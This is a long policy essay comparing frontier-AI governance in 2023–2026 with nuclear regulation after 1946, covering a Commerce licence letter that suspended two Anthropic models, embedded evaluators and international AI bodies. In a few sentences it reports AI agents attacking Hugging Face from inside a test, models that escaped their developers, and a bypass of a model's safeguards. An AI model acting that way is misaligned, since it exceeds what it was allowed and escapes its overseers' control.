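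Congress also gave the AEC control of information in a new category called "restricted data", which covered the design of weapons, the production of bomb material and the use of that material to generate power. This information was secret from the moment somebody thought of it until the AEC decided to release it. Nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for making bombs or bomb material, and Congress revoked existing patents on such inventions, again with compensation.

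Founding the AEC therefore meant reorganising a state programme, which helps explain how it could start with such strong powers after 17 months. Those powers gave the government control of the technology but didn't restrain the government itself, which kept enlarging its stockpile.

### Governing what companies own

By 2022 companies had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked, according to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law. Companies also control the computers and employ most of the people who know how the models work. Horowitz and Kahn argue that governments can't withhold any ingredient of AI the way they can withhold plutonium. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have got them into China, and better algorithms can reduce the number a developer needs.

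A government in this position can get something quickly only by asking for it, so developers made pledges first and signed testing agreements soon after. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, many of the other leading developers did not join Anthropic and OpenAI in testing with the American AI centre until 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the early agreements did not require anyone to publish the test results. Outsiders therefore relied largely on what a developer chose to publish about its model.

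Ownership also changed who lobbied. Those who lobbied over the 1946 Act were mostly soldiers and scientists, because almost no company had a nuclear product to protect. AI developers have products worth billions, and they helped to weaken New York's RAISE Act before it took effect. They have also influenced measures that would not have bound them, as happened at the White House in May 2026.

### The order and the letter

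After the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials in April 2026, the White House began drafting an order on testing such models. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to a 21 May signing ceremony for the first version, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks had telephoned President Trump that morning to pass on a worry in the industry that voluntary reviews could become a licensing system.

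Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. The May draft had given the government up to 90 days with a new model, and some industry officials had wanted 14. The signed version set the period at 30 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether its model qualified, give the government access before other trusted partners got it, and work with officials to choose those partners. Trump also specified that none of this authorized "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance,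 or permitting requirement".

Ten days later, on 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5, its new model for the general public, or Mythos 5, a version with weaker safeguards for selected organisations. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Lutnick sent the letter after officials had failed to persuade the company to pause the release of its newest models, an administration official told Axios (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

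According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

The letter followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June Anthropic described the results as a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Its later account, reported by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, said that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic also pointed out that American and British government testers had helped to probe Fable's safeguards before launch. This voluntary testing had taken place as intended, but officials acted on a tip from Amazon.

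### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a group of trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Four days later Commerce lifted all the controls, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after 19 days offline.

Anthropic had added a safeguard against the method Amazon reported, and accepted that the safeguard would frustrate some legitimate users. It had also promised to give the government wider early access, work with officials on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments. That makes these promises stronger than those in the White House Accord, because Anthropic has already seen what the government can do to a company that refuses a request.

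OpenAI got similar treatment before its next launch. Two White House offices asked it to restrict GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first such request before a launch, which seems inconsistent with its own report that officials had tried to make Anthropic pause. It was at least the first that a company is known to have accepted. On 26 June OpenAI released the model to around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. By 7 July the administration had cleared a wider launch, as a second *Scoop* (2026) from Axios reported, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July.

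OpenAI described its own restraint as voluntary, and Fortune (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's case. But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI must have noticed what had just happened to Anthropic. Nobody has published evidence that the government explicitly threatened OpenAI, but it had little need to do so two weeks after the letter to Anthropic.

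### Whether this amounts to licensing

In that article for the liberal think tank, Adam Conner accepted that no single step had created a licensing system but argued that the steps together had. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and asks which models it covers, who may read the framework, and whether a company that takes part can still share its models with other governments. He could not answer these questions because the framework was still secret.

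People with quite different politics agree with him. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had called the order an involuntary system in practice by 26 June. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the "worst version" of licensing because officials acted after release and without an agreed threshold. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that even some in the industry began to miss Biden-era regulation.

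"Licensing" fairly describes what happened to two companies that summer, but it may be too strong a word for what has happened since. No law requires developers to ask permission before launching a model, and Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that in September the vice-president was still praising cooperation over regulation. Applicants for a real licence know that they need one, whereas a company now has to guess whether a request from the White House is optional.

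### How fast a state can act with the powers it has

The government got what it wanted within a few hours of Lutnick signing the letter, but making the decision took far longer. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* counts roughly two months between the announcement of Mythos and a coordinated response. Even so, nothing in the AEC's record of 1946 and 1947 happened as quickly as the letter took effect, and no legislature could act that quickly.

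Commerce moved quickly partly by skipping steps. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials regularly send private "is-informed" letters, which tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Officials have mostly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and a letter covering every foreigner in the world was new.

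The legal basis was also weak in places. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce claimed for the first time that an AI model is itself a controlled technology and that letting someone use it over the internet counts as exporting it. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had taken the opposite view of remote access to software. Members of Congress had introduced a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests they thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, and the case was still pending when Commerce lifted the controls.

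Four days before the letter, another Just Security article predicted that courts would immediately stop any attempt to require permits without a plausible basis in statute. The prediction may still be right about the law, but the government got what it wanted in less than three weeks, and courts rarely settle a new question that quickly.

The letter applied only to foreigners, but Americans also lost access because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A developer that checked passports could have kept serving Americans. Commerce also did not stop anyone from training a model or testing it internally. The administration's control over the release of GPT-5.6 did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. Agents running partly on that model began the attack from inside a test, just after the administration had cleared the model for public release.

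On 26 May, 17 days before the letter, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without a settled process, the White House would improvise under pressure and probably overreach. The June episode is good evidence that a state can stop a product quickly without a new law, but much weaker evidence that it can govern an industry that way.

### Assessors inside the companies

Because private companies own the models, officials have to find out what is happening inside those companies. Since October 2026, some developers have let outside assessors in. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

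In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within a scope agreed with the company and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report in October shows why access matters. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. After seeing examples that were not public, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. But the public may not see the evidence even when a reviewer does, as happened when Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November assessment.

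Assessors also depend on employees who will talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI denies that it fired them over safety concerns or for speaking out, and all three dispute its account.

The comparison with bank examiners makes these arrangements look stronger than they are. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can restrict the bank's business, and the bank cannot end the visit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at reactors on similar terms since the late 1970s, more than twenty years after private companies entered the industry. Resident assessors arrived at AI companies much sooner, but they have no right to stay.

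### Civil reactors after 1954

Civil nuclear power is a better comparison for the ownership of AI than the state-built bomb, because private companies built reactors for profit and the government had to regulate them from outside.

President Eisenhower signed a new Atomic Energy Act on 30 August 1954. It allowed companies to own reactors, but only with a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC published detailed licensing rules in January 1956 and issued the first construction permits for large private power reactors that May, to utilities in Illinois and New York. A small reactor at Vallecitos in California received the first private power reactor licence on 31 August 1957. Two days later Eisenhower signed the Price-Anderson Act, which settled who would pay for an accident.

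| Step | Civil nuclear power, from the 1954 Act | AI, from ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval before launch | Required from the start | China, 8½ months. US, case by case from 42½ months, with no statute. EU, not required |
| Detailed rules for approval | 16½ months | US framework, 44 months, unpublished |
| First permits to build | 20 months | No permit needed to train a model in the US, the EU or China |
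| Liability law | 36 months | EU product liability rules that cover software, due to apply from 9 December 2026 (48 months). No federal US statute for frontier AI |

The starting dates in this table favour nuclear power, because its timeline begins with the law that let companies into the industry, whereas companies were building AI long before anyone thought of licensing it. That difference is also the most important finding of the comparison. Congress kept private owners out of nuclear power for eight years and required licences in the same law that admitted them, so no company could ever run a power reactor without permission.

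The companies also needed the government. It owned their fuel until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964, and they wanted protection from lawsuits. Insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, while a 1957 AEC study estimated that the worst accident it considered could cause up to $7 billion in damage. The Price-Anderson Act added up to $500 million of government cover and capped total liability at $560 million, or 8% of that estimate. The Act protected the industry at least as much as the public. AI developers have no comparable need for government fuel or insurance, so legislators have less to bargain with.

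Requiring a licence did not guarantee a good decision. In August 1956 the AEC approved an experimental reactor near Detroit, although its own safety advisers had written that they lacked the information to be sure it would be safe there. The AEC tried to keep their letter secret. Trade unions challenged the permit, and in 1957 Congress required the AEC to publish its advisers' reports and hold hearings on reactor applications. The unions lost in the Supreme Court in 1961, and part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt. The AEC's judgement looks poor, but its opponents could challenge a formal decision and, within about a year, had a right to see the safety advice in later cases. Nobody outside the companies and the government has a comparable right to see the American AI framework.

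The comparison with reactor licensing has limits. A reactor took years to build on a fixed site, which gave the AEC time to study the plans, while Frazier and Rozenshtein cite an observation that developers had recently released six AI models in three months. In 2023, Chatham House preferred drug regulation as a model, with staged launches and strict audits. GPT-5.6 launched in stages, but officials never published the conditions for moving from one stage to the next. If frontier AI is more like a bomb than a power station, the nuclear precedent is stricter than licensing, because Congress never let companies own bombs.

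### Excuse or aggravation

Private ownership reasonably excuses some of the delay in AI law. In 1946 Congress could give powers to people who already had the factories, scientists and secrets. Legislators in 2023 had none of these, and a badly written licence could have kept out small developers or stopped useful products. Comparing the American 12 months with the EU's 20 without allowing for this makes the EU look slower than it was.

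Private ownership becomes a weaker excuse for the lack of regulation as time passes. Government testers have studied frontier models for three years, and the 1954 Act shows that a government can license private companies without owning what they build. In June 2026 the American government also showed that it could block a release. It had the expertise to ask for restrictions and the will to impose them, so the continuing lack of a federal statute is due more to politics than to private ownership.

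Private ownership also makes the lack of a law more serious. When the state owned every reactor, a gap in the licensing rules put nobody at risk, because companies could not build reactors. A gap in the rules for AI leaves companies free to go ahead, and competition gives them a reason to hurry. A president could slow the bomb programme by ordering the AEC to do so, but needs a statute, the company's consent or another letter like Lutnick's to slow a frontier developer.

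Opponents of licensing worry that it will be abused. The James Madison Institute argues that whoever inherits a choke point will use it as a political weapon, and Conner, from the other side of politics, imagines an administration giving early access to its own party and not to the opposition. Both dangers are real, but they exist without a licensing statute too, because Commerce already controls the choke point, with no published criteria and no duty to explain its decisions. Anthropic, which had just lost its two best models to that power, responded by asking for a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process. Congress passed an imperfect version of such a law for nuclear power within three years of opening the field to private industry.

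## One country first, or many at once

Until August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, so the AEC controlled every bomb in the world. No AI agency has been in that position. By the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, China, the EU and South Korea had adopted binding rules, and six countries had opened safety institutes. AI institutions appeared in many places at once, whereas it is only partly true that nuclear institutions began in Washington and spread.

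### The other early nuclear bodies

The Soviet Union and France set up national atomic bodies before McMahon introduced his bill in the US Senate. Stalin created a Special Committee two weeks after Hiroshima and put Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, in charge of building a bomb. In October 1945 Charles de Gaulle's provisional government founded the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique, a research agency for science, industry and defence. Canada's parliament created an Atomic Energy Control Board in August 1946, the month Truman signed the American Act. Britain's Atomic Energy Act followed in November and gave control to the minister of supply, whose department was soon working on a British bomb. India and Sweden had national bodies by the end of 1948.

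Four years after Hiroshima, at least seven countries had an atomic agency, board or state company. After nearly the same length of time, ten countries have AI safety institutes or equivalents. The gap between the nuclear and AI records looks much larger in a list that includes only the American agencies and the treaties.

But most of these bodies did very different work from an AI safety institute. Canada's board was a regulator, while the Soviet and French bodies were set up to develop nuclear technology. The Soviet Union, Britain and France had all tested bombs by 1960. Opening an AI safety institute does not bring a government closer to having its own frontier model.

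"US first" describes the proposals better. American officials wrote the plan that the UN commission argued over, and Eisenhower's speech led to the IAEA. But the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, had pressed Truman for the talks that produced the Agreed Declaration, and Ireland began campaigning at the UN in 1958 for what became the NPT.

### What connects the AI bodies

Apart from the summits, governments have tried to connect their AI work in at least six ways. The table shows where the main powers stand on each.

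| Arrangement | US | China | UK | EU | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of institutes | Member | Outside | Coordinator | Member | First testing guide finished in 2026 |
| Council of Europe convention | Signed | Outside | Signed | Ratified | One ratification, five needed |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Objects to both | Supports | Supports | Supports | First report and first meeting in July 2026 |
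| World AI Cooperation Organization | Outside | Founder | Outside | Outside | 37 members |
| US-China dialogue | Member | Member | Outside | Outside | Incident channel agreed in September 2026 |
| Manchester Compact | Invited | Invited | Proposer | Invited | Planned for 2027 |

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. India has an institute but is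 not on the list. Members compare ways of testing models but have no right to inspect companies or each other. In February the American centre's parent agency, NIST (2026), promised the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposed in September 2024 that the network could grow into an international AI agency. Members would start with joint evaluations, agree on safeguards at the summits, monitor compliance and eventually try inspecting data centres. Countries that refused could lose access to advanced chips. The proposal allowed "years or decades" for this, so the network is not late by that standard, but no summit has agreed on safeguards for it to monitor.

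The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* explains that the treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from the organisation's own members. Twenty countries and the EU have signed. The entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database lists one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The EU declared that it would apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act, so developers there probably gained few new duties.

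The UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists and other experts in August 2025. It appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against (United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026)). The American delegate called the panel and the accompanying Global Dialogue on AI Governance a "significant overreach" by the UN. The panel reviews existing research every year and cannot investigate a company. Delegations from 163 countries came to the first Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in New York in May 2027 (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026)).

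The American position has changed since 1946, when the United States was the only country with the bomb. It had asked for the UN commission, and nobody voted against it. Eighty years later the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, voted against a panel that only writes reports.

### China's bodies

The founders of the network left China out, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) noted, and China is still not a member. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, reports that foreign contacts told Chinese officials that China would need an institute even to be considered for an invitation. Several parts of the bureaucracy competed to control the institute, and the government settled for the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which joins up existing laboratories and universities. Some of these are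 influential, but Sheehan finds it unclear whether the association gives them any power they didn't already have. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the association as mainly a voice for China abroad.

The Chinese government has since founded its own international body. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and eight more joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Most members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and none is in the EU. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network of institutes. WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), though its stated priorities are to support the UN, provide training and technology to poorer countries, and match those who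 need AI with those who can supply it. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards.

### Britain's plan for the G20

In September 2026, while the United States held the G20 presidency, the group's ministers backed an American push to avoid creating new AI regulators (TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*). Britain takes over the presidency in 2027 and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives four aims:

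- People can tell when AI is going wrong, and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The British government is putting an international agreement on AI regulation ahead of a domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), had promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary". The G20 works by consensus, so Britain will have to persuade the American government, which campaigned against new regulators a year earlier, to support independent checks. Even then, a G20 agreement would be another voluntary commitment unless governments wrote it into their own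 laws.

### How parallel building inflates the count

When many countries build at once, the number of institutions grows faster than the amount of oversight. Ten institutes and the network that connects them would count as eleven bodies, even if the institutes all tested the same OpenAI model. CnAISDA and the French institute mostly gave a new name to people who already worked elsewhere. The nuclear count is less inflated because the AEC, Canada's board and the Soviet committee each handled their own country's reactors and uranium.

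It is more useful to count the governments that can compel a frontier developer to do something. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that international governance could concentrate on five to ten companies, because so few can afford the largest training runs. Most of these companies are American or Chinese.

A government can regulate AI developers in two ways. It can act where their staff and computers are, which gives it some chance of controlling how they build a model, or it can set conditions for selling the finished model to its citizens. The American and Chinese governments can do both. California can do more than most countries because several leading developers have their headquarters there. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Britain has no frontier AI law to apply to it. The EU and South Korea rely mainly on setting conditions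 for sale, though South Korea's fines are much smaller.

Sheehan reports that China's Cyberspace Administration, which already makes companies test their models for political content, has expanded its focus over the past two years to include cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents. In 2025 two organisations under the regulator published a framework that also covers loss of human control, and officials are using it to plan new technical standards. If those standards become part of the compulsory tests, China will have a licensing system for some of the dangers that worry Western institutes. Sheehan thinks the regulator has little experience of discussing these risks with foreign officials.

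### What several governments gain

The clearest gain from having several regulators is a backup when one country retreats. Just over six months after Trump revoked Biden's reporting order, the EU's duties on general-purpose models began to apply to the same companies. If the United States had been the only regulator, as it was for bombs in 1946, nothing would have replaced the order. The backup was incomplete, since the European Commission could not fine anyone for another year.

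The EU also shows how a government can reach foreign companies through its market. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, but both replied when the Commission questioned them in October 2026 about their escaped models. This works only while a company wants to sell in Europe. In July 2024 Meta withheld its new Llama models that handle images as well as text from the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation.

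Shared test methods are a smaller but real gain, because two teams can get different scores from the same model if one lets it use more computing power or grades its answers less strictly. The network's first guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), gives testers common advice on such settings. AISI says the guide also covers how to get a model's best performance, so that testers do not conclude a model is safe because they tested it badly. Members have not yet agreed on a guide to testing agents, the kind of system that attacked Hugging Face, but they plan to work on one next.

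### What it costs

Companies may face conflicting duties from different governments. No developer is publicly known to have received two incompatible orders, but Anthropic came close in the summer of 2026. Commerce lifted its licence requirement for foreign users of Fable 5 about a month before the European Commission gained the power to demand access to models for its evaluators. If the requirement had still been in force then, Anthropic might have needed an American licence to comply with a European demand. The secret American framework could create a similar conflict if it stops companies from sharing their models with other governments.

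Building institutions in parallel also duplicates work. The panel led by Yoshua Bengio, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, already reviews research on AI risks, and the UN panel now covers much of the same research. The overlap may be worthwhile, because the UN's experts come from every region and also look at the benefits of AI, so governments that had little part in the early summits may trust them more.

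The most serious drawback is that the main rivals can each build institutions without the other. The United States has the network and China has WAICO, and neither needs the other's consent to announce progress. The two have agreed only to talk to each other. Trump and Xi Jinping announced an AI dialogue in May 2026 and agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting incidents, at a summit that produced "no major breakthroughs" (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Before the November round in Shenzhen, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

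Whether the talks produce results depends partly on each country's own institutions. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that leaders can create only "a channel rather than a process" unless each side has agencies able to test models, define thresholds and follow through. Sheehan is less troubled by the lack of a deal because he expects domestic measures to matter most for now and thinks the talks can still help each side learn about risks and testing.

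The nuclear record supports some of that patience. The United States and the Soviet Union sat on the same UN commission from 1946 and still took 18 years after Hiroshima to ban any of their nuclear tests. So separate institutions are not the main reason rivals fail to agree, though they make it easier for rivals to stop trying to reach an agreement.

### One new model in three jurisdictions

Suppose a company in California finishes a frontier model in December 2026 and wants to sell it in the United States, Britain and the EU.

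| Stage | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and internal use | No permit needed, but California receives summaries of the risks | No AI-specific duty | Company notifies the Commission that the model is above the threshold |
| Testing before launch | Up to 30 days of voluntary government access | AI Security Institute tests it if the company agrees | Company must assess and reduce the risks |
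| Launch | No licence under any AI statute, but Commerce may demand an export licence | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| After launch | Commerce can still demand a licence, and California can seek penalties | Only older laws apply | Commission can request a recall and fine a company that refuses |

In the United States, the Commerce Department could probably stop the launch within hours by sending another letter like the one about Fable 5. Few companies would launch first and argue about legality later.

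Nobody in Britain could stop the model on the ground that it was too dangerous. The communications regulator can ask a court to block a service that breaks online safety law, and the data protection regulator can order a company to stop misusing personal data, but neither power is much use against a model that is good at hacking. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has one of the world's best-staffed AI institutes to advise him, but he still had to telephone Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis in late November to ask what they were seeing in their own research and how worried they were.

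The European Commission could act only after the launch, and would have to hear from the company first. National regulators in the EU can sometimes move faster under older laws. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks. The order came four months after ChatGPT's release and seven months before the first AI safety institute opened.

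For an American model, the US government can in practice decide for all three markets, while the EU can decide only for its own. When Commerce acted against Fable 5, British and European customers lost the model too, although their own governments had no say in the decision. If the Commission ordered a recall, the company could keep selling the model in America.

None of the three has a clear, tested power to stop the company from using the model internally. Even Commerce could not recall the copies if the company published the model for anyone to download. Narayan told a London audience that openly distributed models make it impossible for a country to be "an isolated island". This is a good reason for Britain to want the Compact, and for the Compact to include China.

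## Whether safety bodies keep their purpose

Every interval measured so far ends on the day a body opened or a rule took effect. The British AI Safety Institute opened 11 months after ChatGPT's release, but that early start helps only while its staff keep looking for dangerous abilities in new models. A table of founding dates would still list it as an early safety institute even if ministers had turned it into an export agency in its second year.

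Outsiders rarely see a mission change while it is happening, so they have to rely on signs. The strongest is a change in the body's legal duties, since staff have to carry those out whatever they think of them. It also matters whether staff still publish results that embarrass somebody, and who the director reports to, because that person may be able to overrule a finding. Directors who leave after a few months and a budget too small for the job are weaker evidence, because both can have ordinary causes, and a new name is probably the least informative sign, though it is the easiest to notice.

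### A regulator with a duty to promote

When Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, the same law told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to "encourage widespread participation" in the peaceful uses of atomic energy and to protect the public from its hazards. This gave the AEC a dual mandate to promote and regulate the same technology, while it also continued to make nuclear weapons.

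According to Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010), Congress acted mostly out of fear of falling behind. Few people in Washington thought the country needed nuclear electricity soon, but Britain was making progress, and an AEC commissioner had warned of a "nuclear power race" that the Soviet Union might win.

The commissioners of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wanted rules that would protect the public without deterring investors. They paid for some of the companies' research and lent them fuel for seven years without the usual charge, then judged whether the same companies' reactors were safe. The first application under this programme was for the reactor near Detroit that the AEC approved in 1956 despite its advisers' doubts. While AEC staff were still reviewing the application, the chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he intended to go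 to the ground-breaking ceremony.

The two duties came into open conflict over emergency cooling. If a large pipe breaks, a reactor can lose the water that cools its fuel, and an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. The AEC had long relied on the containment building around the reactor to hold in any radiation. In 1967 an AEC task force reported that the building might fail if the emergency cooling did not work, so safety now depended on a system that hardly anyone had tested. The AEC was planning an experimental reactor in Idaho to test it, but diverted money from the project to the fast breeder, a more advanced type of reactor that it was eager to develop.

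In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests of emergency cooling on an electrically heated core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90% of the water escaped through the break that had let out the original coolant. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the tests did not prove that emergency cooling would fail in a real one.

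The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and withheld them from the congressional committee that oversaw it. Utilities were pressing for faster licences at the time, and the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. In June 1971 the commissioners published interim rules before their task force had finished its study. News of the tests came out, and critics called for all 11 operating plants to shut down. The AEC then held public hearings, which took 135 days over a year and a half and exposed disagreements among its experts. The final rule changed the interim one in small but important ways.

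The dual mandate did not clearly produce a dangerous rule. Walker and Wellock report that the AEC's regulatory staff took the failed tests seriously, and the interim rules forced some plants to run at lower power. The clearer harms were delayed safety research and lost public trust. Walker and Wellock wrote their history for the agency that replaced the AEC, which might have given them a reason to judge the AEC harshly, but they credit its regulators with conscientious work.

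### The split

Congressional staff considered separating the AEC's two jobs, promoting and regulating nuclear power, soon after the Detroit permit. They advised against it, mainly because they thought it would be hard to recruit qualified people for purely regulatory work. In October 1971 Seaborg's successor, James Schlesinger, warned the industry not to expect the AEC "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles", but the AEC still had a legal duty to promote nuclear power.

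President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. Congress found in the Act that separating licensing from the other work of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was in the public interest. The Act created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which attributes its founding to criticism of the AEC's conflict of interest. Walker and Wellock also trace the founding to Nixon's request to Congress, after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and presumably license them faster.

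*Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) reports that the AEC's non-regulatory work went to a separate energy research agency when the NRC opened in January 1975. The AEC's dual mandate over civil nuclear power had lasted a little more than 20 years.

Separation did not prevent accidents. Four years later, about half the reactor core at Three Mile Island melted. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators did not realise that the reactor was losing water and cut the flow to a trickle.

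### The IAEA's two jobs

The IAEA, too, has promoted nuclear technology and inspected its use since it was founded, but nobody has split the two jobs. Combining them was partly a bargain, because governments without nuclear technology had more reason to accept inspectors from an agency that also offered help with power, medicine and farming.

*Can a dual mandate be a model* (Law and Ho, 2023) looks to this arrangement for lessons because people have similar hopes and fears about AI. The arrangement is attractive for AI because most countries have no frontier developer, so an international body that offered only inspections would give them little reason to join. China's WAICO already promises its members training and technology.

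Technical help can spread the danger a safety body was set up to limit. In a 2014 study cited by Law and Ho, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries receiving IAEA help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Some of those countries may have asked for help because they already wanted a bomb, so the finding doesn't prove that the help caused the weapons programmes. An AI agency that handed out capable models to attract members would run a similar risk.

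The IAEA's conflict is still milder than the AEC's was, because the IAEA does not license reactors. Its staff never have to choose between approving an unsafe plant and holding back an industry they are supposed to promote.

### The renamings

Since 2023, officials have dropped the word "safety" from the names of the summits, the two original institutes and the network of institutes.

| Date | Old name | New name | What happened to the work |
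|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to Feb 2026 | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit, then AI Action Summit (Paris) and AI Impact Summit (New Delhi) | Hosts widened the subject from severe risks to economic benefits |
| Feb 2025 | UK AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | Staff stopped covering bias, took on crime and kept testing models |
| June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Staff kept testing models and gained duties to the industry |
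| Dec 2025 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Members still compare test methods |
| By Oct 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | Duties hardly changed |

The AI summits dropped "safety" from their title before they changed their subject. The word was gone by the Seoul meeting, where companies made the strongest pledges of the series. The subject moved away from severe risks only in Paris, nine months later.

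Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the British institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. He said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team to study criminal uses of AI. These changes narrowed the institute's remit but did not obviously make its staff friendlier to developers.

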